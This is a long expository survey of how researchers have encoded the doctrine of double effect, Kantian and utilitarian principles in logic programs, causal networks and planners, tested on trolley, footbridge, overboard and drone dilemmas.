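Their trolley world combines Switch and Footbridge. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of a side track, and another is on a bridge. The trolley starts on section 0 of the main track. The agent can throw the switch or push the person off the bridge onto section 2. Two events happen automatically: `run` moves the trolley forward by one section, and `crash` occurs when the trolley and some people are on the same section. A crash kills those people and takes the trolley off its section.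 Because `crash` has priority over `run`, the trolley stops there.

### Causing and preventing

In this program, an event causes a fluent if the event occurs and the fluent is one of its effects. A fluent causes an event if the fluent holds, the event occurs, and the fluent is a precondition of the event. The program links these steps into chains, such as the one from the push to the man's position on the track to the crash.

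The researchers deliberately traced causes through the chain of actual events instead of using the simpler definition, that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw another. Her throw broke the bottle, but it doesn't meet the simpler definition because the bottle would have broken without her. Following the chain of actual events leads back to her throw and so correctly identifies it as the cause.

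Saving people from a trolley is harder to represent, since it consists in something not happening. The program counts an event E1 as preventing an event E2 if it meets three conditions:

1. E1 ends a fluent from which a chain of possible causes leads to E2.
2. All of E2's other preconditions hold.
3. E2 never happens.

The program derives the possible chain from the general descriptions of effects and preconditions. It can therefore infer that a trolley on section 2 would have reached section 4, without simulating a second history in which the agent acts differently.

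### The rules that forbid an act

The moral layer starts from rights, which the program treats as a special kind of fluent. An event is undesirable if it ends a right, so a crash that ends somebody's life is undesirable. The program then applies the doctrine of double effect.

An act must not be undesirable in itself. The push meets this condition because its only direct effect is to change where the man is. The researchers held that pushing somebody off a bridge is wrong, but that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself.

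They merged the conditions about means and intention into one, on the ground that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. This takes four rules, because an act can do good by causing a good event or by preventing a bad one, and can do harm in the two corresponding ways. The trolley cases depend on this one:

```
impermissible(A) :- occurs(A, T), consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
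```

One rule forbids an act that causes one undesirable event that prevents another. Other rules forbid an act that harms more people than it benefits. For instance, if the programmer puts five people on the side track and one person on the main track, throwing the switch becomes impermissible. An integrity constraint then removes every solution that contains an impermissible act.

The program's output for the two actions runs as follows:

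| Step | The agent throws the switch | The agent pushes the man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the trolley goes to side section 0 | the man lands on main section 2; the trolley runs to section 1 |
| 1 | it runs to side section 1 | it runs to section 2 |
| 2 | it runs to side section 2 | it hits the man, who dies, and stops |
| 3 | it runs to side section 3 | |
| 4 | it hits the person there, who dies | |
| What prevents the crash with the five | throwing the switch | the crash with the man |
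| Verdict | permissible | impermissible |

The crash on the side track prevents nothing, because no path leads from there to the five people. The crash on the main track stops the trolley, which would otherwise have reached them, so the rule above applies without anyone having to label either death.

The world model also has a flaw. In the printed output, the switch puts the trolley on the side track in step 0, but the trolley also runs to main section 1, so it is in two places for one step. A priority missing from the printed rules then removes the copy on the main track. The flaw doesn't change the verdict, but the programmer evidently still has to model the physics correctly even when it is separated from the ethics.

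The program also requires the agent to choose exactly one of the two actions, so when it decides to throw the switch, it is choosing between two ways of killing one person. People who judge Switch compare throwing the switch with doing nothing. Adding a harmless action called `wait` would fix this. No rule forbids waiting, so in Switch the program would return both waiting and throwing the switch as permissible. This would fit the question participants are usually asked better than ACORDA's preference for a single decision does.

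The world model is general enough to apply to two cases its builders did not report, Loop and Man-in-front, and the rule would forbid turning the trolley in both. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so the crash with the man on it would prevent the crash with them. The model would also find prevention in Man-in-front, because the possible chain follows the track past the man to the five, and the definition of prevention does not depend on whether the heavy object behind him would have stopped the trolley anyway. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test permits turning the trolley in Man-in-front, as did most participants in the web study.

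### A logic for beliefs and intentions

Like ACORDA, this program ignores the agent's reasons for throwing the switch. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thought that a faithful version had to represent the agent's state of mind. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, they used the deontic cognitive event calculus, which adds operators for mental states and duties to an event calculus:

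| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **B**(*a*, *t*, φ) | agent *a* believes at time *t* that φ |
| **K**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* knows at *t* that φ |
| **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* intends at *t* that φ |
| **O**(*a*, *t*, φ, χ) | if φ holds, *a* ought at *t* to see to it that χ |

The φ inside an operator can itself contain operators, so the language can express one agent's beliefs about another's intentions.

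Ordinary logic handles such statements badly. Suppose Moe is the owner of the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic allows us to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", and it then follows that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption. The researchers' theorem prover, ShadowProver, blocks the replacement by hiding each statement about a mental state behind an opaque symbol before it calls an ordinary prover. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) explain in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that if the ordinary prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the special rules for beliefs and duties, adds whatever follows from them, and tries again.

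Under one of these rules, an agent intends to do its duty in a situation if it believes it is in that situation, has the duty, and believes it has the duty.

### The conditions of double effect

The formulas in the following table are simplified. In them, Γ stands for everything the system has on record about the world, σ for the situation and α for the act. The symbol ⊢ means that a proof exists, and ⊬ means that no proof exists. The system looks ahead to a time horizon *H*, and μ gives the utility of each fluent at each moment.

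| | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Γ ⊬ **O**(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬α) | No proof shows that the act is forbidden. |
| F2 | Γ ⊢ Σμ(started) − Σμ(ended) > γ | Up to *H*, the fluents that the act starts are worth more than those it ends, by more than γ. |
| F3a | Γ ⊢ **I**(*a*, *t*, *good*) | The agent intends at least one good effect. |
| F3b | Γ ⊬ **I**(*a*, *t*, *bad*) | No proof shows that the agent intends any bad effect. |
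| F4 | Γ ⊢ ¬(*bad* ▷ *good*) | No bad effect is a means to a good one. |
| F5 | none | The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for this act. |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left F5 for later because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is computationally hard. Without F5, the list has no condition that rules out an action when the agent had a less harmful option. Throwing the switch and killing a man would still meet the conditions even if a rock on the bridge could stop the trolley. The rules of Berreby and colleagues also lack such a condition, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a requirement to seek less harmful alternatives as part of any plausible account of double effect.

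F1 and F3b are satisfied when a proof is missing. This reverses the policy that Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed in 2006, under which a robot would perform only acts it could prove permissible. An omission from Γ now favours the agent, because F3b holds if nobody records a malicious intention. The absence of a proof is also difficult to establish, since no general procedure can confirm it for every set of first-order formulas. The researchers acknowledged that this would eventually cause efficiency problems.

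The threshold γ in F2 sets how much good the act must do on balance. In the simulations, a person being dead has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. If each death counts once, killing one person to save two scores 1 and passes, while killing one to save one scores 0 and fails. Berreby and colleagues' program would allow an act that kills as many people as it saves.

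The printed formula is slightly different, because it adds up utilities over every moment until the horizon. Somebody who is dead for ten moments therefore contributes −10, and the number of lives that γ represents depends on the length of the horizon. The formula also subtracts only the value of fluents that the act ends. The people on the track are alive when the agent acts, so saving them does not end their being dead, and strictly the formula adds nothing for saving them. The researchers simulated each case with and without the act, and their program presumably compared the two outcomes.

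### When one effect is a means to another

The symbol ▷ in F4 carries most of the weight. To find out whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the system deletes from Γ every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the bad effect. It then checks whether the good effect still comes about:

```
bad ▷ good   if   Γ proves good, and
                  Γ without the entities in bad proves not-good
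```

This automates Thomson's test, using deletion where she supposed that the victim had been absent. Both tests classify the man's death as a means in Footbridge and as a side effect in Switch.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called the definition "far from perfect" and gave the example of somebody hitting a window with a bat and the window breaking. Both events involve the window, so deleting the entities in the first event trivially makes the second impossible.

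A similar problem arises when the agent is among the victims. Suppose a robot throws the switch and the current destroys it. Deleting the robot also deletes its act, so the trolley keeps going and the robot's destruction counts as a means, even though the destruction contributed nothing to the rescue.

### The two simulations

The researchers simulated Switch and Footbridge with two people on the main track instead of five, because the conditions only require more than one person. They gave the system a duty to save both people, from which it derived that the agent intends to save them.

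| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | satisfied | violated |
| Verdict | permissible | impermissible |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds to verify F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together, bringing the total to a little over four seconds. That is fast enough for a demonstration but too slow for a real trolley emergency, and the 39 formulas describe a very small world.

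The footbridge case fails only F4. It passes F3b because the agent intends to save two people and the system records no intention to kill the third. F4 doesn't mention intentions, so the logic's ability to represent them, which distinguishes it from the earlier programs, didn't help separate the two cases. The paper also claims to cover Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, but dropping F4 to allow for that doctrine would make the system approve the push too.

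Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe these as successful simulations of scenarios that researchers had used to test for double effect in people. The scenarios come from the web study by Hauser and his colleagues, but the simulation does not use the participants' answers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compared the system's two verdicts with what the doctrine implies, and most participants happened to agree with the doctrine in both cases. Berreby and colleagues likewise called their program's single choice consistent with experimental findings.

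A program that forbade only physical contact, or only personal force, would have passed the same two cases. The Loop case would have been a more informative test. Under their published definitions, both systems forbid turning the trolley in Loop, although a small majority of the web participants accepted it.

### Building an agent and checking one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed two uses for their conditions. In one, an engineer builds an agent in the logic from the start, and the system can derive the agent's intentions, as it did in the simulations. The engineer has to supply a model of the world, a utility function, a threshold and a classification of acts as forbidden, neutral or obligatory. The researchers assumed the utility function and noted that one may be very hard for a machine to learn.

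The conditions could also serve as a separate layer that checks an existing system, whatever its design. The checker would need access to the system's intentions and to what it is forbidden to do, because behaviour and utilities are not enough to establish compliance. For example, two self-driving cars might each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, only the other complies with the doctrine. The checker also cannot infer an intention from a high utility, because most people would value winning a million dollars without intending to win it.

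A system that reveals only its inputs and outputs therefore cannot be verified in this way. It could be made to report its intentions, but the result would depend on its honesty. A planning program is easier to verify because its goal is explicit. For such programs, the researchers sketched a rule under which an effect is a means if one action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the good result. The push in Footbridge is a plan with a single action, so it would contain no means under this rule unless the planner treated the trolley's impact as a further step.

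Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) later suggested checking people. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* describes hypothetical guns that an AI system can lock. In one simulation, the system proves in less than a second that it must lock an attacker's gun. In another, it takes three seconds to prove that it must leave the police's guns unlocked, because double effect permits killing the attacker to save four officers. Doing this outside a simulation would require accurate information about what the person holding the gun intends.

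The second verdict depends on how one tests whether a harm is a means. The 2017 definition requires the system to delete the attacker, which also removes the threat. The officers still survive, so his death counts as a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test keeps the attacker but removes the harm to him. He goes on shooting, so the harm counts as a means, and the doctrine forbids the shot. The two tests agree about the trolley cases because the victims there are not the source of the danger.

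### Self-sacrifice

Both systems would forbid a man on the footbridge to jump in front of the trolley, since his body would be the means of stopping it. Many people regard such a sacrifice as heroic. The traditional defence of self-sacrifice is that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and only foresees his own death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan answers that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, everyone would say the harm was intended as a means, and that the same holds when he throws himself.

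Govindarajulu and colleagues describe an extended doctrine that accepts Kagan's classification but changes the rule. An agent may use bad effects as a means if it knows that they are confined to itself. This permits the jump but still forbids the push. It also forbids pushing a heavy volunteer who asks to be pushed, because the person who pushes is not the one who dies.

The exception requires what philosophers call *de se* knowledge, which is knowledge about oneself as oneself. A robot might know that robot 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is robot 7. In that case, it could not be sacrificing itself knowingly. The 2019 paper sketches a proof procedure for a small version of the logic, but that version does not yet express *de se* knowledge.

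The extended conditions also require the agent to believe, at the time of the act, that the act is not forbidden and that its net benefit exceeds γ. An agent who is wrong about where the side track leads can therefore satisfy the conditions while killing more people than it saves. That is reasonable for judging blame, but an engineer who wants to prevent deaths also has to check that the agent's beliefs are true.

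### How finely to describe the harm

If the agent on the footbridge wants the man's body to stop the trolley but would be delighted if he survived, it is unclear whether the man's death is a means.

Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Its best-known example is Foot's potholers, who could say that they intended only to blow a man into small pieces, not to kill him. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, explains that intentions are supposedly so fine-grained that an agent need hardly ever intend harm. The doctrine would then permit many acts it is meant to forbid, unless its defenders can say which effects are too close to harm to count as incidental. Some of them accept very fine distinctions. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a man who defends himself by firing a flame-thrower at an attacker from close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that he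 may intend only to incapacitate the attacker.

In the program of Berreby and colleagues, whether the push is permitted depends on how the programmer divides up events. A single event, `crash`, kills the man, which makes it undesirable, and stops the trolley, which prevents the other crash. The program therefore forbids the push whatever the agent wants. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* uses an argument with the same structure to reply to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Even if a bomber who wants to demoralise the enemy needs only a convincing scene of slaughter, he produces it by killing civilians, so the killing is part of his plan.

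But another programmer could reasonably split the crash in two:

```
effect(hit(man), stopped(trolley)).
effect(hit(man), injured(man)).
precondition(injured(man), die(man)).
effect(die(man), not_alive(man)).
```

If life is the only right on the list, `hit` is no longer undesirable, and `die` no longer prevents anything. No rule applies, so the program permits the push. To restore the usual verdict, the programmer has to add a right not to be struck. The hit is then undesirable in both cases, but it saves the five only in the push case, and saves nobody in Switch. This is Mikhail's solution, a prohibition on battery. It works only if the programmer recognises the more immediate harm and lists it.

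In the deontic cognitive event calculus, F3b and F4 lead to different results. Under F3b, the agent's excuse stands, because the published rules do not derive an intention to kill from an intention to stop the trolley, even if the agent knows that one will lead to the other. Under F4, the excuse fails. The programmer may list the bad effect as the man's death, his injury or the impact, but each description mentions him, so the system deletes him in every case, and without him the trolley runs on.

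This makes F4 the more robust of the two encodings on this point, but deleting a whole person can remove too much. In Thomson's example, the passer-by can throw the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. The result depends on how the programmer names the file, even though the man's death is the same either way. If the file is named `file_of(man)`, every formula about it mentions the man, so deleting him also deletes the file. The passer-by then cannot throw the switch, and the man's death counts as a means. If the file is named `file_1`, deleting the man removes only the statement about its owner, and his death counts as a side effect.

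The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested looking at what the agent intends for the victim instead of at the harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his account, an agent acts in the objectionable way when they deliberately involve someone in something to further their own purpose through that involvement, and the involvement leads to harm. The harm need not be useful or intended. The agent on the footbridge intends the man to be in the trolley's path, so not intending his death is no excuse. The passer-by with the nail file intends nothing for the man.

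Berreby and colleagues' program could not apply this distinction because it could not represent intentions, a feature they planned to add. The deontic cognitive event calculus can already represent intentions, so the system could check for an intention that the man be on the track, and then for harm that results from his being there. Quinn thought this kind of agency could be justified, but only by a larger benefit, which an engineer could express as a second, higher value of γ.

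## 2016–2021: Checking harm in causal networks and action plans

Berreby and colleagues built a system around double effect, as did Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. The HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) project describes a situation once and then applies several moral principles to that description. It builds on a 2016 proposal by Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark, who applied double effect to a dilemma involving robots. In his approach, an act is permissible if a certain formula is true of the description.

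### Causal agency models

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, call such a description a causal agency model. It has these parts:

- **Action variables** stand for what the agent can do, including nothing. Exactly one of them is true in each option.
- **Consequence variables** stand for what may follow, and each is true or false.
- **Structural equations** state what makes each consequence true. They may not run in a circle.
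- **Utilities** give each action and consequence a whole number.
- **Intentions** list what the agent aims at in each action.

Here is their network for Switch, with more readable names and with the collision in place of the death. The 2017 paper has no network for Footbridge, but one can be built in the same way:

```
Switch
  one_hit  := throw
  five_hit := not throw

Footbridge
  one_hit  := push
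  five_hit := not one_hit
```

Hitting the one person has a utility of −1 and sparing him +1. Hitting the five has a utility of −5 and sparing them +5. The agent intends to spare the five.

The utilitarian principle permits whichever option has the highest total. In both networks, acting scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle requires the push as well as the switch.

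Under double effect, an act is also impermissible if one of its bad consequences causes a good one. HERA identifies causes with a but-for test that works almost the same way as Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test. One fact causes another if both hold and the second would not hold if the first were switched off.

| Situation | The one is hit | The five are hit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, after the throw | yes | no |
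| Switch, with the hit on the one switched off | no | no |
| Footbridge, after the push | yes | no |
| Footbridge, with the hit on the one switched off | no | yes |

The harm is necessary to the goal only in Footbridge, where the equation for `five_hit` refers to the collision instead of the agent's act. Unlike Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs, HERA lets a programmer apply a different principle without changing the equations.

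Another principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, rejects an option only if another option is at least as good in every respect and better in some respect. It permits both acting and refraining in both trolley cases, because somebody is worse off either way. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people found dilemmas difficult exactly when the Pareto and utilitarian principles led to different verdicts.

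### Throwing a man overboard

The 2017 paper also includes a case of killing by direct physical means. An overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea.

```
sinks     := not throw_over
man_dies  := throw_over or sinks
three_die := sinks
```

Double effect permits throwing him overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain this by saying that the act is not a but-for cause of his death, since he would otherwise drown with the others. That is a reasonable ground for treating the case differently from Footbridge, but the condition about means does not depend on it. That condition is that his death must not cause the rescue. In these equations it does not, because the boat stays afloat once the crew throws him over, whatever then happens to him.

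If the programmer changes the second equation to `man_dies := throw_over`, the man would survive the sinking unless thrown overboard. The principle still permits throwing him over, with a total of −1 + 3 = 2. Yet participants in the 2009 speedboat experiment strongly disapproved of pushing a passenger overboard to reach five swimmers. To get a refusal, the programmer has to use the battery solution again by adding a variable for the man's being thrown into the water, giving it a negative utility, and making the boat's survival depend on it.

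Small changes to the formula can also change the verdict. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, and prints a stricter condition, under which anything a bad consequence causes must also be bad. Suppose the network for Switch also includes a neutral consequence, with a utility of 0, in which the collision stops the trolley on the side track. HERA's condition still permits throwing the switch, but the condition printed for Juno forbids it.

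*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects more generally that a person has to build the causal model in advance, and the machine cannot revise it in a new environment. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2017. Their partial remedy lets a robot be uncertain about what people value. In their example, the robot does not know whether deaths or cakes are good, and it initially assigns a probability of 0.50 to killing being permissible under double effect. After it sees one person praise a cake and another condemn a killing, this probability falls to 0.20. Under the Pareto principle, it falls from 0.75 to 0.36. The robot can therefore learn utilities, but a person still has to write the model's equations. The paper also sets no probability threshold at which the robot should refuse to kill.

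### Using people merely as means

Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added people to the network and recorded whom each action or consequence affects, and whether for better or worse. A person is treated as an end if some goal of the act affects them for the better and no goal affects them for the worse. The researchers gave two definitions of being treated as a means:

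- **Reading 1.** The act, or something it brings about, affects the person and causes one of the agent's goals.
- **Reading 2.** The act, or anything it brings about, affects the person.

An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. In Switch, the man on the side track is not a means under Reading 1, because the five would survive even if he did. Under Reading 2 he is a means, and no goal benefits him, so throwing the switch is impermissible. Pushing the man in Footbridge is impermissible under both readings.

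| Principle | Throw the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden |
| Kant, Reading 1 | permitted | forbidden |
| Kant, Reading 2 | forbidden | forbidden |

Double effect and Reading 1 both give the usual pair of verdicts, but they differ on other cases. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Nobody suffers, yet the Kantian rule forbids the gift unless Bob also makes Alice's happiness one of his goals. The rule permits a man to have his leg amputated to save his life, because the harm serves a goal that benefits him. Double effect forbids the amputation because the harm is a means to his goal. The Kantian rule would also forbid someone on the footbridge from jumping in front of the trolley himself, unless one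 of his goals benefited him.

Goals also create a loophole. Lindner and Bentzen describe an act's goals as some of its consequences, but their formal definition doesn't require a goal to come true. If the programmer lists the heavy man's survival as a goal of the push, the man counts as an end and the push becomes permissible, even though it kills him.

The basic rule also permits a bystander to let somebody drown, since he uses nobody by walking past. The researchers therefore added a principle that favours, among permissible acts, the one whose goals benefit the most people. Under Reading 1, a machine that follows both throws the switch, which benefits five people, but does nothing in Footbridge, because the basic rule forbids the push.

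### From single acts to plans

A robot usually needs several actions to reach a goal, and an action that looks bad alone may be a necessary step towards something good. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore applies such principles to automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Events other than the agent's actions happen at fixed times. In the paper's version of Switch, the agent pulls a lever at time 0, and the trolley enters the side track at time 1 and hits the man at time 2.

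They defined two rules about harm:

- **Do no harm.** Every harmful fact in the final state must still hold there whichever of the plan's actions one skips.
- **Do no instrumental harm.** No harmful fact in the final state may be a means to a goal. It is a means if the goal would fail after one deleted that fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions.

Pulling the lever in Switch violates the rule against doing harm, because the man would live if the agent skipped the action. It does not violate the rule against instrumental harm, because the five would still survive if pulling the lever no longer caused the man's death.

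Lindner and colleagues constructed a plan that passes the first rule but fails the second. Its single action makes a neutral fact *p* and a harmful fact *h* true. An automatic event then achieves the goal if *p* and *h* are both true or both false. The event also makes *h* true, whatever has happened before.

| | *p* before the event | *h* before the event | Goal reached | Harm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
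| The plan as it stands | true | true | yes | yes |
| The action skipped | false | false | yes | yes |
| The action kept, its harmful effect deleted | true | false | no | yes |

The plan passes the first rule because skipping the action doesn't prevent the harm, but it breaks the second rule because deleting the harmful effect makes the goal fail. A machine can therefore use a harm as a means even if the victim would have suffered it anyway.

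### How hard the rules are to check

The researchers tested combinations of effects because deleting one at a time can miss a cause. Suppose an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that people can see an object. Deleting either source of light leaves the room lit, so only deleting both shows that the light was needed. Deleting every occurrence of an action at once can also miss a cause. If pressing a button twice returns a lamp to its original state, deleting both presses leaves the outcome unchanged, and only deleting one shows that pressing matters.

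The number of subsets of a plan's actions doubles with each added action, so a plan with 20 actions has more than a million. The table shows each principle's verdicts and how hard the principle is to check in general. Under the Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, a plan is impermissible if another plan would have avoided any of the harms in its final state.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing | Difficulty of checking |
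|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permitted | forbidden | permitted | polynomial |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | permitted | forbidden | permitted | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |

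"Polynomial" means that the work grows manageably with the length of the plan. Under the deontological principle, the program only checks a label on each action. For a co-NP-complete rule, one bad combination is enough to prove a plan impermissible and is quick to confirm, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. The PSPACE-complete principles also require comparing the plan with others the agent could have followed, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These classifications describe worst cases, and a trolley plan with one action is trivial to check under all six principles.

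The rule that takes the least computation gives both of the usual verdicts, but only because the researchers assigned pushing a utility of −1 and pulling the lever a utility of 0. Berreby and colleagues had treated pushing as neutral in itself. In the planning version, double effect forbids the push for two reasons: pushing has negative utility, and the man's death is used as a means. The second reason would be enough on its own, but it depends on a description in which a single fact, `deadOnTrack`, represents both the man's death and the obstacle that stops the trolley.

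The double-effect verdict on doing nothing is not in the paper but follows from its last condition, that the final state must have a positive total. After doing nothing, the total is 1 − 5 = −4. (Strictly, doing nothing is not a plan for saving the five, because it does not reach that goal.)

Under this condition, people whom the act does not affect can also change the verdict. If an agent turns a trolley from one person onto another, the person saved counts +1 and the person killed counts −1, so the total is 0 and the plan fails. Adding a third person who is alive and in no danger raises the total to 1, and the plan passes. The 2017 version avoids this by adding up only the consequences that the act causes.

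The harm rules also apply only to the final state, so a man whose body stopped the trolley would not count as harmed if he later recovered. Lindner and colleagues note that a programmer can add a fact that becomes true when somebody is hurt and stays true.

### The drone dilemma

In *Embedded ethics* (2018), Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier of ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory, wrote their own formal versions of utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics and double effect. They tested them on Footbridge and on a military case in which a drone has orders to destroy a launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can destroy the launcher, in which case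 the missile will harm the civilians.

| Principle | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, no ranking of people and goods | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, people ranked above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Deontological | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect | unacceptable | depends on how harms and benefits are compared |

Double effect rejects blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is a bad fact used as a means to save the civilians. The researchers found this result questionable, since one might expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. The result also depends on their handwritten statement that the drone's destruction leads to the civilians' safety. HERA's test could give the opposite answer if its network instead lets the drone's presence in the missile's path protect them. The civilians would then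 be safe even if the drone survived the impact, so its destruction would be a side effect.

For the attack on the launcher, the verdict depends on how the program compares harms with benefits. The harm is injury to the civilians, and the benefits are an intact drone, a completed mission and a safe factory. The attack passes a rule that requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, because the researchers assumed that the injury is proportionate to saving the factory. The other rule requires each benefit to have at least one harm proportionate to it, and the attack fails because injuring people is not proportionate to keeping a drone intact.

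Bonnemains and colleagues list many subjective choices in their encoding. Somebody has to select the facts, mark them as good or bad, judge the nature of each decision, and rank and compare the outcomes. They argue that formal definitions make this subjectivity easier to locate, though they don't remove it. Their own example supports this, because it contains a conflict that a reader might not notice in ordinary language. The utilitarian version ranks any benefit to people above any benefit to goods, while the double-effect version treats harm to people as proportionate when weighed against a factory.

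In Footbridge, their version of double effect rejects both options. It rejects the push because pushing is bad in itself and uses the man's death as a means, and it rejects doing nothing because five deaths are out of proportion to one man's survival. In HERA, refraining has no consequences of its own. A programmer who makes the five deaths a consequence of doing nothing therefore gives up most of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and may leave the machine with no acceptable option.

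### People's judgments of robots

Most experiments on trolley cases describe a human agent, but a robot builder may need to know how people would judge a robot. Malle and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a variant of the trolley dilemma in which the agent was a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot. Bonnemains and colleagues report that participants' judgments of the behaviour depended on which agent acted. Lindner and colleagues accepted in 2017 that such differences cast doubt on using existing moral theories for robots.

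The way a robot presents its decision can also affect how much people blame it. *Felix Lindner Publications* summarises a pilot study that Lindner and Hanna Stellmach published in 2018. They showed 80 people a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision, and expressing either certainty or uncertainty. Participants who did not already know the dilemma seemed to blame the uncertain robot more for the same action. The uncertainty had less effect on how wrong they thought the action was, and no significant effect on their impression of the robot. This is awkward for HERA, because one reason for giving a robot several principles was that it could hesitate or express uncertainty when they conflicted.

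Which judgments a machine should be compared with depends on its purpose. If a program is meant to explain how people judge each other, its verdicts should match their judgments about human agents. *The rise of robot ethics* argues that people will expect social robots to have at least some of the moral competences they expect of one another, so judgments about humans are a sensible starting point. But it also calls for continuous evidence that people find the robots suitable as social partners. If a robot will act among people, judgments about a robot that looks like it are more relevant, since the 2015 study found differences even between two kinds of robot.

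The question put to participants also has to match what HERA produces. HERA classifies an option as permissible or forbidden, so ratings of blame don't test its output directly. Even if people excused robots for killings they condemned in humans, a designer would still need a reason to build that difference into a machine.

### What it would take to represent force

None of these principles needs a variable for touch or muscular force. In HERA, a push by hand, a push with a pole and a trap door all have the same network, in which the act causes the collision and the collision saves the five. The principles therefore give the same verdict on all three, although the 2009 participants rated the trap door about a point more acceptable. A programmer could label pushing as bad and opening a trap door as neutral, as in the planning version of Footbridge, but this only stipulates the difference.

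To derive it, the program would need a physical description of how the agent's effort reaches the victim. Here is one way to write it:

```
force(A, P) :- muscles_move(A, X), pushes_on(X, P).

pushes_on(X, X).
pushes_on(X, Z) :- rigid_contact(X, Y), pushes_on(Y, Z).

forbidden(A) :- force(A, P), means(A, P).
```

Here `force` holds when the agent pushes the man by hand or with a pole in rigid contact with him, but not when the agent drops him through a trap door, because the agent's muscles move only a switch. Physical contact would need a separate predicate.

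If `means` follows Reading 1 of the Kantian rule, the last line also distinguishes the two stories about Joe on the narrow footbridge, as Mikhail's battery rule does, because Joe needs the push to reach the switch but does not need the collision.

This rule forbids only pushes, so it permits Drop Man and cannot replace the principle against instrumental harm for anyone who wants to forbid that case too. It also does not yet apply to a robot, which has motors instead of muscles. A programmer could count the force of a motorised arm as the robot's own, but the 2009 experiments tested only human agents, so they don't show whether people would judge a push by such an arm the same way.

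## 2012–2018: Graded judgements and uncertain harm

The programs described so far mostly classify an act as permitted or forbidden and treat its effects as certain. Yet participants in the web study by Hauser and his colleagues disagreed, especially about Loop, and a single verdict cannot show how divided they were. People also seldom know exactly what their actions will cause. Between 2012 and 2018, several researchers represented both the disagreement and the uncertainty with numbers.

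### Inferring what the agent wanted

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, tried to predict what share of people would call an act permissible. They modelled an observer who sees somebody throw a switch and works out why. The observer represents the agent's choice as an influence diagram, a network of decisions, states of the world and utilities. Here is a simplified one for Switch:

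```
throw? -> track taken -> five hit? -> five die? -> utility of the five
                      -> one hit?  -> one dies? -> utility of the one
```

The agent follows the plan with the highest expected utility. To find out what she intends, the model removes parts of the diagram and checks whether her best plan changes. Her intention is the smallest set of outcomes whose removal changes the plan. In Switch, she would still throw the switch if the man on the side track were not at risk, so his death is a side effect. If the five were not at risk, she would leave the switch alone, so she intends to save them. Under this test, the agent in Loop intends to hit the man but not to kill him, which agrees with Mikhail's account of battery.

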